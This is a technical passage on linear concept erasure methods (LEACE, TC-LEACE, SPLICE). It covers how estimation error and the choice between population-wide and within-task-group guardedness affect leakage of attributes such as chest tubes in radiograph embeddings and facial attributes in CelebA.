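The eraser P maps the estimated difference δ̂ = δ + ξ to zero, so Pδ = −Pξ. After erasure, the population difference is the part of the estimation error ξ that P did not remove, with its sign reversed. P removes only one of d directions, so nearly all of the error remains if the concept is strong.

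For weaker concepts a little geometry gives the size. In a space with many dimensions, a random error is almost perpendicular to δ. The vectors δ, ξ and δ̂ then form a right-angled triangle, and the squared length of what remains is

‖Pδ‖² ≈ κ‖δ‖² / (‖δ‖² + κ).

This is close to κ when δ is long, and close to ‖δ‖² when δ is short compared with the error. In the second case, the eraser has removed almost none of the concept.

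If both classes are normal, a score along the remaining difference has an AUROC of Φ(‖Pδ‖/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For d = 768, the size of BERT's representations, this gives:

| Original difference, in standard deviations | AUROC before erasure | After erasure, 1,000 examples per class | After erasure, 10,000 examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
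| 1 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.61 |

For a strong concept, the remaining difference in averages is about 1.24 standard deviations with 1,000 examples per class and 0.39 with 10,000. With the smaller sample, the V-information for log-linear models is exactly zero on the fitting data but at least 0.14 nats in the population, by the bound that links V-information to the difference in averages.

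Further improvement is slow because halving the difference takes four times as many examples. Lowering the AUROC to 0.55 would take almost 50,000 examples per class, and lowering it to 0.51 would take about 1.2 million. The size of the smaller class matters most, so with 1,000 examples of one class and 100,000 of the other, the AUROC is still 0.73. Of the 19,237 chest X-rays that He and colleagues study, 1,423 show a chest tube. Even an eraser fitted to all 19,237 images could leave an ideal linear attacker with an AUROC of about 0.7 on new patients.

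These figures depend on several assumptions:

- The fitting examples are independent, and new examples come from the same distribution. Scans from another hospital may have different class averages however large the fitting sample was.
- Both classes have the same covariance matrix, and the AUROC formula also needs them to be normal.
- The attacker knows the direction of the remaining difference. A real attacker has to estimate it from labelled examples, so He and colleagues use the formula only as a rough upper reference.

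The figures are the same for the LEACE eraser and mean projection, since both destroy the single direction δ̂.

### What has been proved

This is an order-of-magnitude argument, not a theorem. When Ravfogel and colleagues defined empirical guardedness, they left bounds on it to future work. Xu and colleagues had already provided a partial answer in 2020, when they proved that V-information estimated from a sample approaches its population value for predictor families of limited complexity. But their bound requires log-probabilities to stay within fixed limits, which unrestricted log-linear models do not guarantee.

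The closest later result, in *Fair Streaming Principal Component Analysis* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2023), addresses a related problem in which data arrive one example at a time and are too large to store. Their algorithm estimates the difference between two groups' averages and a chosen number of directions in which the groups' second moments differ most. It then compresses the data to directions that avoid all of these. They prove that, with any chosen probability below 1, a finite number of examples is enough to keep the overlap between the retained directions and those to be avoided below a tolerance ε. The remaining difference in averages is then at most ε times the original.

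Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of examples needed to estimate the difference in averages grows at least as fast as

σ² / (p g² ε²).

Here σ measures how far examples lie from their group's average, p is a lower limit on the share of the rarer group, and g is a lower limit on the length of the difference after subtracting any part that the other forbidden directions cover. If the components have similar spread, σ² grows in proportion to d, so the requirement has the same form as the d/n calculation. The requirement grows without limit as the rarer group's share approaches zero.

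However, Lee and colleagues do not bound the loss of a linear predictor. A tiny difference between the averages of two classes is enough to separate them if the data hardly vary in that direction, so a bound on the length of that difference does not by itself limit V-information.

### A simulation with one known direction

In August 2026, Jin and colleagues tested the effect of estimation error using data for which the right answer is known. Each example has 1,024 independent, normally distributed components, and Z is 1 when the first component is at least zero. Setting that component to zero makes the representation independent of Z, so only that direction needs to be erased.

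They drew 14,000 examples and used each for only one purpose. They took balanced samples of different sizes from a pool of 10,000 and fit a mean projection to each sample. They then trained a new logistic regression to predict Z from 2,000 other erased examples and measured its AUROC once on the last 2,000. They repeated this with ten random seeds.

The last column below gives their results. The two columns before it come from applying the triangle argument to this design. If θ is the angle between the estimated and the true direction, the best linear attacker has an AUROC of 0.5 + (2/π) arcsin(sin θ/√2). This formula replaces the earlier one because splitting a normal variable at zero does not produce two normal classes.

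| Examples used to fit the eraser | Angle θ | AUROC of the best linear attacker | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76° | 0.98 | 0.881 |
| 1,000 | 52° | 0.87 | 0.754 |
| 2,000 | 42° | 0.81 | 0.683 |
| 4,000 | 32° | 0.75 | 0.622 |
| 8,000 | 24° | 0.69 | 0.572 |
| True direction given | 0° | 0.50 | 0.499 |

With 100 examples, the eraser removes a direction almost perpendicular to the right one, and with 8,000 the direction is still 24 degrees off. The measured values are lower than the theoretical ones because 2,000 examples are few for learning a direction in 1,024 dimensions, and because the attacker's regression penalised large weights. The 0.572 is therefore specific to this attacker, and one with more labelled data could do better.

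### Reading repeated rounds of erasure

Researchers often erase a direction, train a new probe, and take its success as evidence that the concept occupies further directions. For example, according to Jin and colleagues, *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) estimates the dimension of a physical variable by counting how many orthogonal probes can be trained before performance falls to chance, and interprets counts in the tens as a sign that the variable is widely distributed.

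That inference is unsafe. In the simulation, the concept had only one direction, but a new probe reached 0.881 after one erasure because the eraser had missed part of that direction.

The coordinates can also inflate the number of rounds, as the example with X = (S + N, N) showed, and a further experiment by Jin and colleagues lets us separate the two causes. They repeated the video study's procedure on artificial data in which two of four components encode an angle, so one round, which removes two directions, should be enough. The procedure accepted a second round in 9 of 20 runs with 500 examples, but never with 1,000 or 4,000. They then added the irrelevant components to the relevant ones, an invertible change that loses no information. After this change, the average number of rounds rose with more data, from 1.85 with 500 examples to 2.95 with 1,000 and 5.75 with 4,000, even though they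 stopped every run at eight rounds.

If the extra rounds disappear as the sample grows, that suggests they came from estimation error. Rounds that persist may reflect the choice of coordinates, so even they don't establish that there are extra directions.

Nobody knows the true number of directions in real data, but the leak can be compared with what estimation error would produce. Jin and colleagues used a version of LEACE with a stabilised covariance estimate to erase whether a hand is touching an object from a video model's 1,024-component representations. On one set of images, the AUROC of a new attacker fell from 0.876 to 0.647 as the eraser's sample grew from 100 to 6,000. On a set of video clips, it fell from 0.927 to 0.626 as the sample grew from 100 to 4,000. For a strong concept with a single direction, the d/n formula gives an AUROC of up to 0.72 for the images and 0.76 for the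 clips at the larger sample sizes. Estimation error could therefore explain all of the remaining leak, so these results give no reason to assume a second direction.

### Separate data for eraser, attacker and evaluation

A sound test needs three sets of data with no people in common:

1. Fit the eraser on set A, including any centring and scaling of the representations, and then leave it unchanged.
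2. Apply it to set B and train a new attacker there. Choose the attacker's settings on a part of B kept aside for that purpose.
3. Apply the eraser to set C and measure the attacker's AUROC there once.

Each separation matters, as the expected results for a strong concept with 768 components and an eraser fitted to 1,000 examples per class show:

| Attacker trains on | Evaluation on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
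| All of the eraser's data | Any data | 0.5 exactly |
| Half of the eraser's data | The other half | About 0.19 |
| New data | Other new data | Up to 0.81 |

The value of 0.19 comes from an attacker that scores examples along the difference between the class averages in its half of the data. A small example explains this result. Suppose the erased values are 1 and −1 for both Z = 1 and Z = 0, so the class averages are equal. If one half of the data contains the value 1 with Z = 1 and the value −1 with Z = 0, the other half must contain the reverse, and an attacker trained on the first half ranks the second exactly backwards.

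An attacker who knows that the eraser made the averages equal over the whole dataset can reverse the scores and reach an AUROC of 0.81, so an AUROC below 0.5 in this arrangement does not indicate especially thorough erasure. A hospital that fits the eraser to exactly the records it releases therefore gets perfect guardedness on the release, but someone who already knows the attribute for half of the patients can still learn about the others.

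The data should be split by person or by source, since two scans of one patient are not independent. He and colleagues divide patients into five folds and use each fold once for evaluation. They fit the eraser on 80% of the remaining patients and train the attacker on the other 20%, holding back a tenth of each part to choose settings. Jin and colleagues keep all frames from one source video in the same set. According to their research log, they had already evaluated 1,865 configurations on the official test data, so they took all three sets for this test from the official training data.

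The attacker's AUROC should also be compared with what chance alone can produce. He and colleagues shuffled the chest-tube labels in the attacker's training data among patients with the same diagnosis, which breaks any real link with the embeddings. Over 20 shuffles, the 97.5th percentile of the AUROC within diagnosis groups was about 0.58. In a test of that size, an AUROC of 0.55 would be weak evidence of a leak, and 0.50 would not rule out a small one.

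## Guardedness across the population and within task groups

A hospital that shares X-ray embeddings so that others can detect pneumothorax (W) must expect recipients to learn each patient's diagnosis. That diagnosis is also evidence of whether the patient has a chest tube (Z). In the data that He and colleagues study, 88% of images with a tube show pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. Someone who sees only the diagnosis can therefore predict which images show a tube with an AUROC of 0.886.

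He and colleagues call this imputation. They use "leakage" only for what the embeddings reveal about Z among patients with the same diagnosis. An eraser fitted to all patients together does not target this leakage. In November 2026, they proved that when a yes-or-no task label W is associated with Z, a representation cannot linearly guard Z both overall and within each value of W unless it loses its linear signal for W.

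### A forced difference of 0.6

Suppose that W = 1 for 80% of the group Z = 1 and for 20% of the group Z = 0. A linear task score rises by 1 on average from W = 0 to W = 1 in both groups. Let m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>0</sub> be the two groups' average scores at W = 0. Their overall averages are then m<sub>1</sub> + 0.8 and m<sub>0</sub> + 0.2. If the representation linearly guards Z, these must be equal, so

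m<sub>1</sub> = m<sub>0</sub> − 0.6.

| Group | Average score at W = 0 | Average score at W = 1 | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z = 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Z = 1 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

At the same value of W, the group Z = 1 now scores 0.6 lower. A linear predictor applied only to examples with W = 1, or only to those with W = 0, can use this difference to predict Z.

The difference between the groups can also depend on W, if the score rises by different amounts in each. For example, the score could be 0 in both groups at W = 0, then rise to 1 for Z = 0 and 0.25 for Z = 1 at W = 1. Both groups can still average 0.2 overall, even though they differ by 0.75 at W = 1.

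The forced difference also makes the score worse at its task. Suppose that both groups are equally large and that scores are normally distributed around the averages in the table with a standard deviation of 0.5. The AUROC for W compares examples with W = 1 to examples with W = 0, and the effect depends on which groups they come from:

| Example with W = 1 | Example with W = 0 | Share of pairs | AUROC without the difference | AUROC with it |
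|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same group | Same group | 32% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Z = 1 | Z = 0 | 64% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Z = 0 | Z = 1 | 4% | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| All pairs | | 100% | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Pairs that follow the association between W and Z become harder to rank, and they always outnumber the pairs that go against it.

### The proof from total covariance

The general result follows from splitting the covariance of X and Z into a part within the task groups and a part between them. Let t be the share of examples with W = 1. For each value w of the task label, let ρ<sub>w</sub> be the share of examples with Z = 1, μ<sub>w</sub> the average representation, and c<sub>w</sub> the covariance of X and Z. The law of total covariance gives

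Cov(X, Z) = (1 − t)c<sub>0</sub> + tc<sub>1</sub> + t(1 − t)(ρ<sub>1</sub> − ρ<sub>0</sub>)(μ<sub>1</sub> − μ<sub>0</sub>).

If X linearly guards Z overall, the left-hand side is zero. If X also guards Z within each task group, c<sub>0</sub> and c<sub>1</sub> are zero. That leaves

(ρ<sub>1</sub> − ρ<sub>0</sub>)(μ<sub>1</sub> − μ<sub>0</sub>) = 0.

So either Z is equally common in both task groups, which means W and Z are not associated, or the task groups have the same average representation. In the second case, X also linearly guards W, so no linear predictor can use X for the task.

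In the example, the covariance between the score and Z is −0.096 within each task group. The average score is 0.52 at W = 1 and −0.12 at W = 0, so the between-group part of the covariance is 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.096. The two parts cancel, so the score is uncorrelated with Z across the population even though it is correlated with Z within both task groups.

### Independence and separation

A similar conflict arises in fair classification. A prediction Ŷ satisfies independence if it is statistically independent of Z, and separation if it is independent of Z within each value of W. For yes-or-no decisions, separation means both groups have the same true positive and false positive rates.

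Suppose that in both groups, a classifier accepts 90% of the examples with W = 1 and 10% of those with W = 0. With the shares from the example, it accepts 74% of the group Z = 1 and 26% of the group Z = 0. The gap of 48 percentage points is the difference between the groups in how common W = 1 is (60 points) times the difference between the two acceptance rates (0.8). The gap is zero only if W and Z are not associated or the classifier accepts both values of W equally often.

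Linear guardedness across the population is a version of independence, and linear guardedness within task groups is a version of separation. Both concern only the averages of linear scores. He and colleagues also prove that full independence and separation conflict for representations. If X is independent of Z, and W and Z are associated, no score computed from X can be both informative about W and independent of Z within each value of W. Nonlinear erasers that aim for independence therefore face the same conflict.

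The conflict is less strict when the task has more than two labels. Suppose labels 0, 1 and 2 have shares of 50%, 30% and 20% in one group and 20%, 30% and 50% in the other. If a score averages 1 for label 1 and 0 for the other two labels in both groups, its overall average is 0.3 in each group. The score meets both conditions, but its average does not distinguish label 0 from label 2, the two labels whose shares differ between the groups.

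### When knowing W reveals a hidden concept

Even without an association between W and Z, guardedness overall does not imply guardedness within task groups. Let W and Z be independent fair coin tosses, coded 0 or 1, and let X be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match:

| W | Z | X |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

X is 0 or 1 equally often whatever the value of Z, so it is independent of Z. But anyone who knows both X and W can work out Z, because Z equals X when W = 0 and 1 − X when W = 1. The covariance of X and Z is 0.25 in the first task group and −0.25 in the second, which averages to zero.

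This X is useless for predicting W, but in the four-corners example a linear classifier can predict the task label. Let W be 1 when the second coordinate is positive. LEACE leaves these data unchanged, yet within each task group the first coordinate determines Z. Deleting that coordinate would guard Z both overall and within the groups while preserving the signal for W, so the two kinds of guardedness are compatible here. LEACE does not guard Z within the groups because it is designed only for overall guardedness.

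### Erasing within each task group

He and colleagues propose a variant called task-conditional LEACE, or TC-LEACE, which makes c<sub>0</sub> and c<sub>1</sub> zero and leaves the covariance between task groups unchanged. It defines one new concept per task group. For the group W = 1, the concept T<sub>1</sub> equals Z − ρ<sub>1</sub> when W = 1 and zero otherwise, and T<sub>0</sub> is defined the same way for W = 0. The covariance of X with T<sub>1</sub> is t times c<sub>1</sub>, so using ordinary LEACE to erase T<sub>0</sub> and T<sub>1</sub> together removes the covariance within both groups. Like LEACE, TC-LEACE makes the smallest mean squared change that achieves this.

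The result is a single affine map that removes at most two directions. The data holder needs labels for W and Z to fit it, but can then apply it to every embedding without knowing the patient's diagnosis.

TC-LEACE gives up overall guardedness. With c<sub>0</sub> and c<sub>1</sub> at zero, the erased representation satisfies

Cov(X, Z) = (ρ<sub>1</sub> − ρ<sub>0</sub>) Cov(X, W).

The embeddings can therefore still help a linear predictor predict Z, to the extent that they reveal W and W is associated with Z. In the 80/20 example, guardedness within task groups would allow a score of 0 at W = 0 and 1 at W = 1 in both Z groups, although the groups' overall averages would be 0.8 and 0.2.

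### Chest radiographs

The medical experiment uses 19,237 chest radiographs from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand, on which experts outlined the chest tubes. Pneumothorax is present in 3,196 images, of which 1,253 also show a tube. RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest radiographs, turns each image into 768 numbers.

He and colleagues trained attackers on patients who had not been used to fit the eraser and tested them on further patients. One attacker received only the embedding, and they measured its AUROC for detecting the tube over all patients. Another also received the diagnosis, and they measured its AUROC among patients with the same diagnosis. In each case they used separate validation data to choose between logistic regression and a small neural network. They also trained probes for pneumothorax to measure how much erasure reduced performance on that task.

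| AUROC | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, attackers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis with an AUROC of 0.771, well above the roughly 0.58 that chance could produce. An audit over all patients would have missed this, because the attackers' overall AUROC was 0.804, below the 0.886 that the diagnosis alone achieves. Only about a fifth of the pairs made up of one patient with a tube and one without share a diagnosis, so an attacker can do well on those pairs and still have an unremarkable overall AUROC.

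In an earlier paper, *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026) train a model that compresses images or speech for a noisy channel, and fit a separate LEACE eraser for each task label. They refit the erasers every five passes through the data because the model could otherwise learn to move the concept into directions that a fixed eraser leaves unchanged. The receiver picks an eraser using a predicted task label. On celebrity photographs, with smiling as W and sex as Z, attackers predicted sex with 54.8% accuracy, compared with 58.0% from the task label alone. Eid and colleagues conclude that the representation reveals no more about sex than the task prediction does. The chest radiograph results show that this does not follow, because an attack can be less accurate than the task label alone even when the representation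 leaks the concept within task groups.

The linear pneumothorax probe lost 0.176 in AUROC after LEACE, and 73% of that loss came from pairs of patients who differed in whether they had a tube, as the 0.6 example would suggest. Compared with images that show neither a pneumothorax nor a tube, the probe recognised the two kinds of pneumothorax as follows:

| AUROC of the linear probe | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
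|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax with a tube | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| Pneumothorax without a tube | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |

Before erasure, a collapsed lung was easier to detect in patients with a tube, probably because the probe used the tube as a shortcut. After LEACE, it was much harder to detect.

TC-LEACE recovered 76% of the linear probe's loss, with practically the same leakage within diagnoses. Part of this gain could come from preserving the shortcut, but TC-LEACE also did better than LEACE on patients without tubes. Over all patients, attackers were more successful against TC-LEACE (0.857) than against LEACE (0.804). That difference reflects the association that the diagnosis reveals anyway, so a population-wide audit would wrongly rate TC-LEACE as the leakier eraser.

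Estimation error also contributes to these figures. When He and colleagues fitted the erasers to the same embeddings that they then attacked, so that the guarantees held exactly, the results for attackers who knew the diagnosis were:

| AUROC for the tube, same diagnosis | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no pneumothorax | 0.564 | 0.502 |
| Logistic regression, pneumothorax | 0.530 | 0.483 |
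| Neural network, both groups | 0.740 | 0.655 |

LEACE leaves a modest linear leak that estimation error cannot explain. Most of the leakage in the main experiment is nonlinear, and neither LEACE nor TC-LEACE guarantees protection against that kind. On new patients, TC-LEACE was slightly worse than LEACE against logistic regression, because only about 100 of the images used to fit TC-LEACE showed a tube without pneumothorax.

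Another method, orthogonalization, made the groups easier to tell apart within diagnoses, raising the neural network's AUROC from 0.877 to 0.944. Other researchers had proposed this method for chest radiographs. It subtracts the difference between the two groups' overall averages. The 80/20 example suggests why the AUROC rose. Suppose a score equals W, and so reveals nothing about Z beyond W. The groups average 0.8 and 0.2. Subtracting the difference of 0.6 from everyone in the group Z = 1 gives them scores of −0.6 or 0.4, while everyone else still has 0 or 1. The overall averages are now equal, but each person's score reveals their group.

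### Eighty-five pairs of facial attributes

One pair of medical labels cannot show how these effects depend on the strength of the association, so He and colleagues also used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as smiling or wearing earrings. They tested 85 pairs of attributes, with one attribute in each pair as W and the other as Z, using four general-purpose image encoders: CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE. The strength of association is the difference between the two Z groups in the share of photographs with W = 1. It ranged from 0 to 0.68 and was below 0.11 for about two thirds of the pairs.

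After LEACE, neural networks without access to W had an average AUROC of 0.863 to 0.903 on new people, depending on the encoder, compared with 0.538 to 0.554 for linear attackers. Within task groups, attackers given W reached 0.860 to 0.900, so LEACE left at least 91% of the original leakage, measured as AUROC above 0.5. With CLIP, a logistic regression given W averaged 0.579, and 0.619 for the most strongly associated third of the pairs, as the covariance argument predicts.

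A formula based on the forced difference also predicted how much performance linear task probes would lose. On pairs from different groups, its estimates were within about 0.003 of the actual loss on average. The formula uses only measurements from the unedited embeddings, so a data holder can estimate the loss before erasing anything. It was less accurate on the radiographs, where it predicted a loss of 0.146 and the actual loss was 0.128, partly because LEACE's guarantee holds only approximately on new patients.

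Before the main experiment, He and colleagues hypothesized that TC-LEACE would reduce this loss without adding noticeable leakage. The radiograph data supported this, but the CelebA data did not. TC-LEACE lowered the average loss on CelebA from between 0.011 and 0.014 to between 0.004 and 0.007. However, correcting for the twelve tests raised the p-values to between 0.056 and 0.109, above the chosen threshold of 0.05.

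The results varied with how strongly W and Z were associated. In the most strongly associated third of the pairs, TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the loss. In the middle third it made almost no difference, and in the weakest third it was slightly worse than LEACE, by less than 0.001. When W and Z are barely associated, there is little forced difference to avoid, and TC-LEACE may remove two directions where LEACE removes one. The part of the hypothesis about leakage did hold, since AUROC within task groups was 0.004 to 0.009 lower after TC-LEACE than after LEACE.

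### Why preserving the task covariance does not help

SPLICE, which later papers call SPLINCE, sets Cov(X, Z) to zero while leaving Cov(X, W) unchanged. Because Cov(X, W) equals t(1 − t)(μ<sub>1</sub> − μ<sub>0</sub>), this also preserves the difference between the task groups' average representations. If W and Z are associated, that difference makes the between-group part of Cov(X, Z) nonzero, so the within-group part must cancel it. Some linear information about Z therefore remains within at least one task group.

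*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* provides independent evidence for this. It trained a separate linear probe for the concept within each task group and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes of Z, for which chance is 50%:

| Task and concept | W and Z agree in training data | Unedited | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
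| Bird type and background | 95% | 92.9% | 86.2% | 86.1% |
| Surgeon or nurse, and gender | 88% | 99.3% | 97.5% | 97.3% |
| Mentions in tweets, and dialect | 90% | 80.9% | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| Toxic comments, and references to gender or sexual orientation | 90% | 75.9% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

A linear probe could still predict gender almost perfectly among surgeons alone or nurses alone. Estimation error is far too small to explain this, because with 21,145 biographies and 128 components it would leave a difference of only about 0.16 standard deviations between the class averages.

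Retrained probes do almost equally well after either eraser because both remove the same direction. SPLICE can still be useful for a frozen model. Holstege and colleagues used it to remove gender stereotypes about professions from the language model Llama 2 7B while preserving factual gender, as in "waitress". Before erasure, a one-unit rise in a profession's factual score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 15.7. The factor was 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLICE, so SPLICE strengthened the model's use of factual gender, which it was meant to preserve. Both erasers removed the preference for "he" in stereotypically male professions.

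### Choosing between the two targets

When data is released for a specific purpose, the choice between guarding Z across the population and guarding it within task groups depends on what recipients are allowed to learn. If they are allowed to learn W, they can infer whatever W reveals about Z, so hiding that association from linear predictors reduces accuracy without protecting anyone. It is then better to guard Z within task groups, which requires the data holder to know the task in advance and have enough examples of every combination of W and Z.

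Overall guardedness makes more sense when the task is unknown, or when recipients should not be able to infer Z even through W. But a linear eraser only prevents linear predictors from inferring Z. After LEACE, the linear pneumothorax score predicted tube status with an AUROC of 0.569, while the neural network's score predicted it with an AUROC of 0.880, about as well as the diagnosis itself did.

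In fairness applications, the choice between guardedness across the population and within task groups depends largely on whether the task labels are reliable. If the labels reflect past discrimination, treating people alike within each label preserves that discrimination, which is a reason to prefer equal averages across the population. If they reflect real differences, such as differences in the prevalence of a disease, erasure across the population suppresses those differences too.

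Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, base the choice on cause and effect. They want predictions that would stay the same if Z had been different and everything else had not. Which statistical condition such predictions satisfy depends on how the data arose:

- If the label causes the features, predictions should be independent of Z within each label. For example, a reviewer's opinion of a film (W) shapes the text of the review, and so does the film's genre (Z).
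- If the features cause the label, and W and Z are associated because of a common cause, predictions should be independent of Z overall. For example, the text of a product review determines how many readers vote it helpful (W). Buyers of books may both write more positive reviews (Z) and vote "helpful" more often.

By this reasoning, erasure for the radiographs should be done within each diagnosis, since the collapsed lung and the tube both affect the image. Veitch and colleagues warn that enforcing the wrong condition may discard more information than necessary.

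*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) shows that counterfactually invariant predictions are conditionally independent of Z, but that conditional independence implies nothing about how close predictions are to being invariant. Guardedness within task groups is weaker than conditional independence, because it constrains only the average of each linear score.
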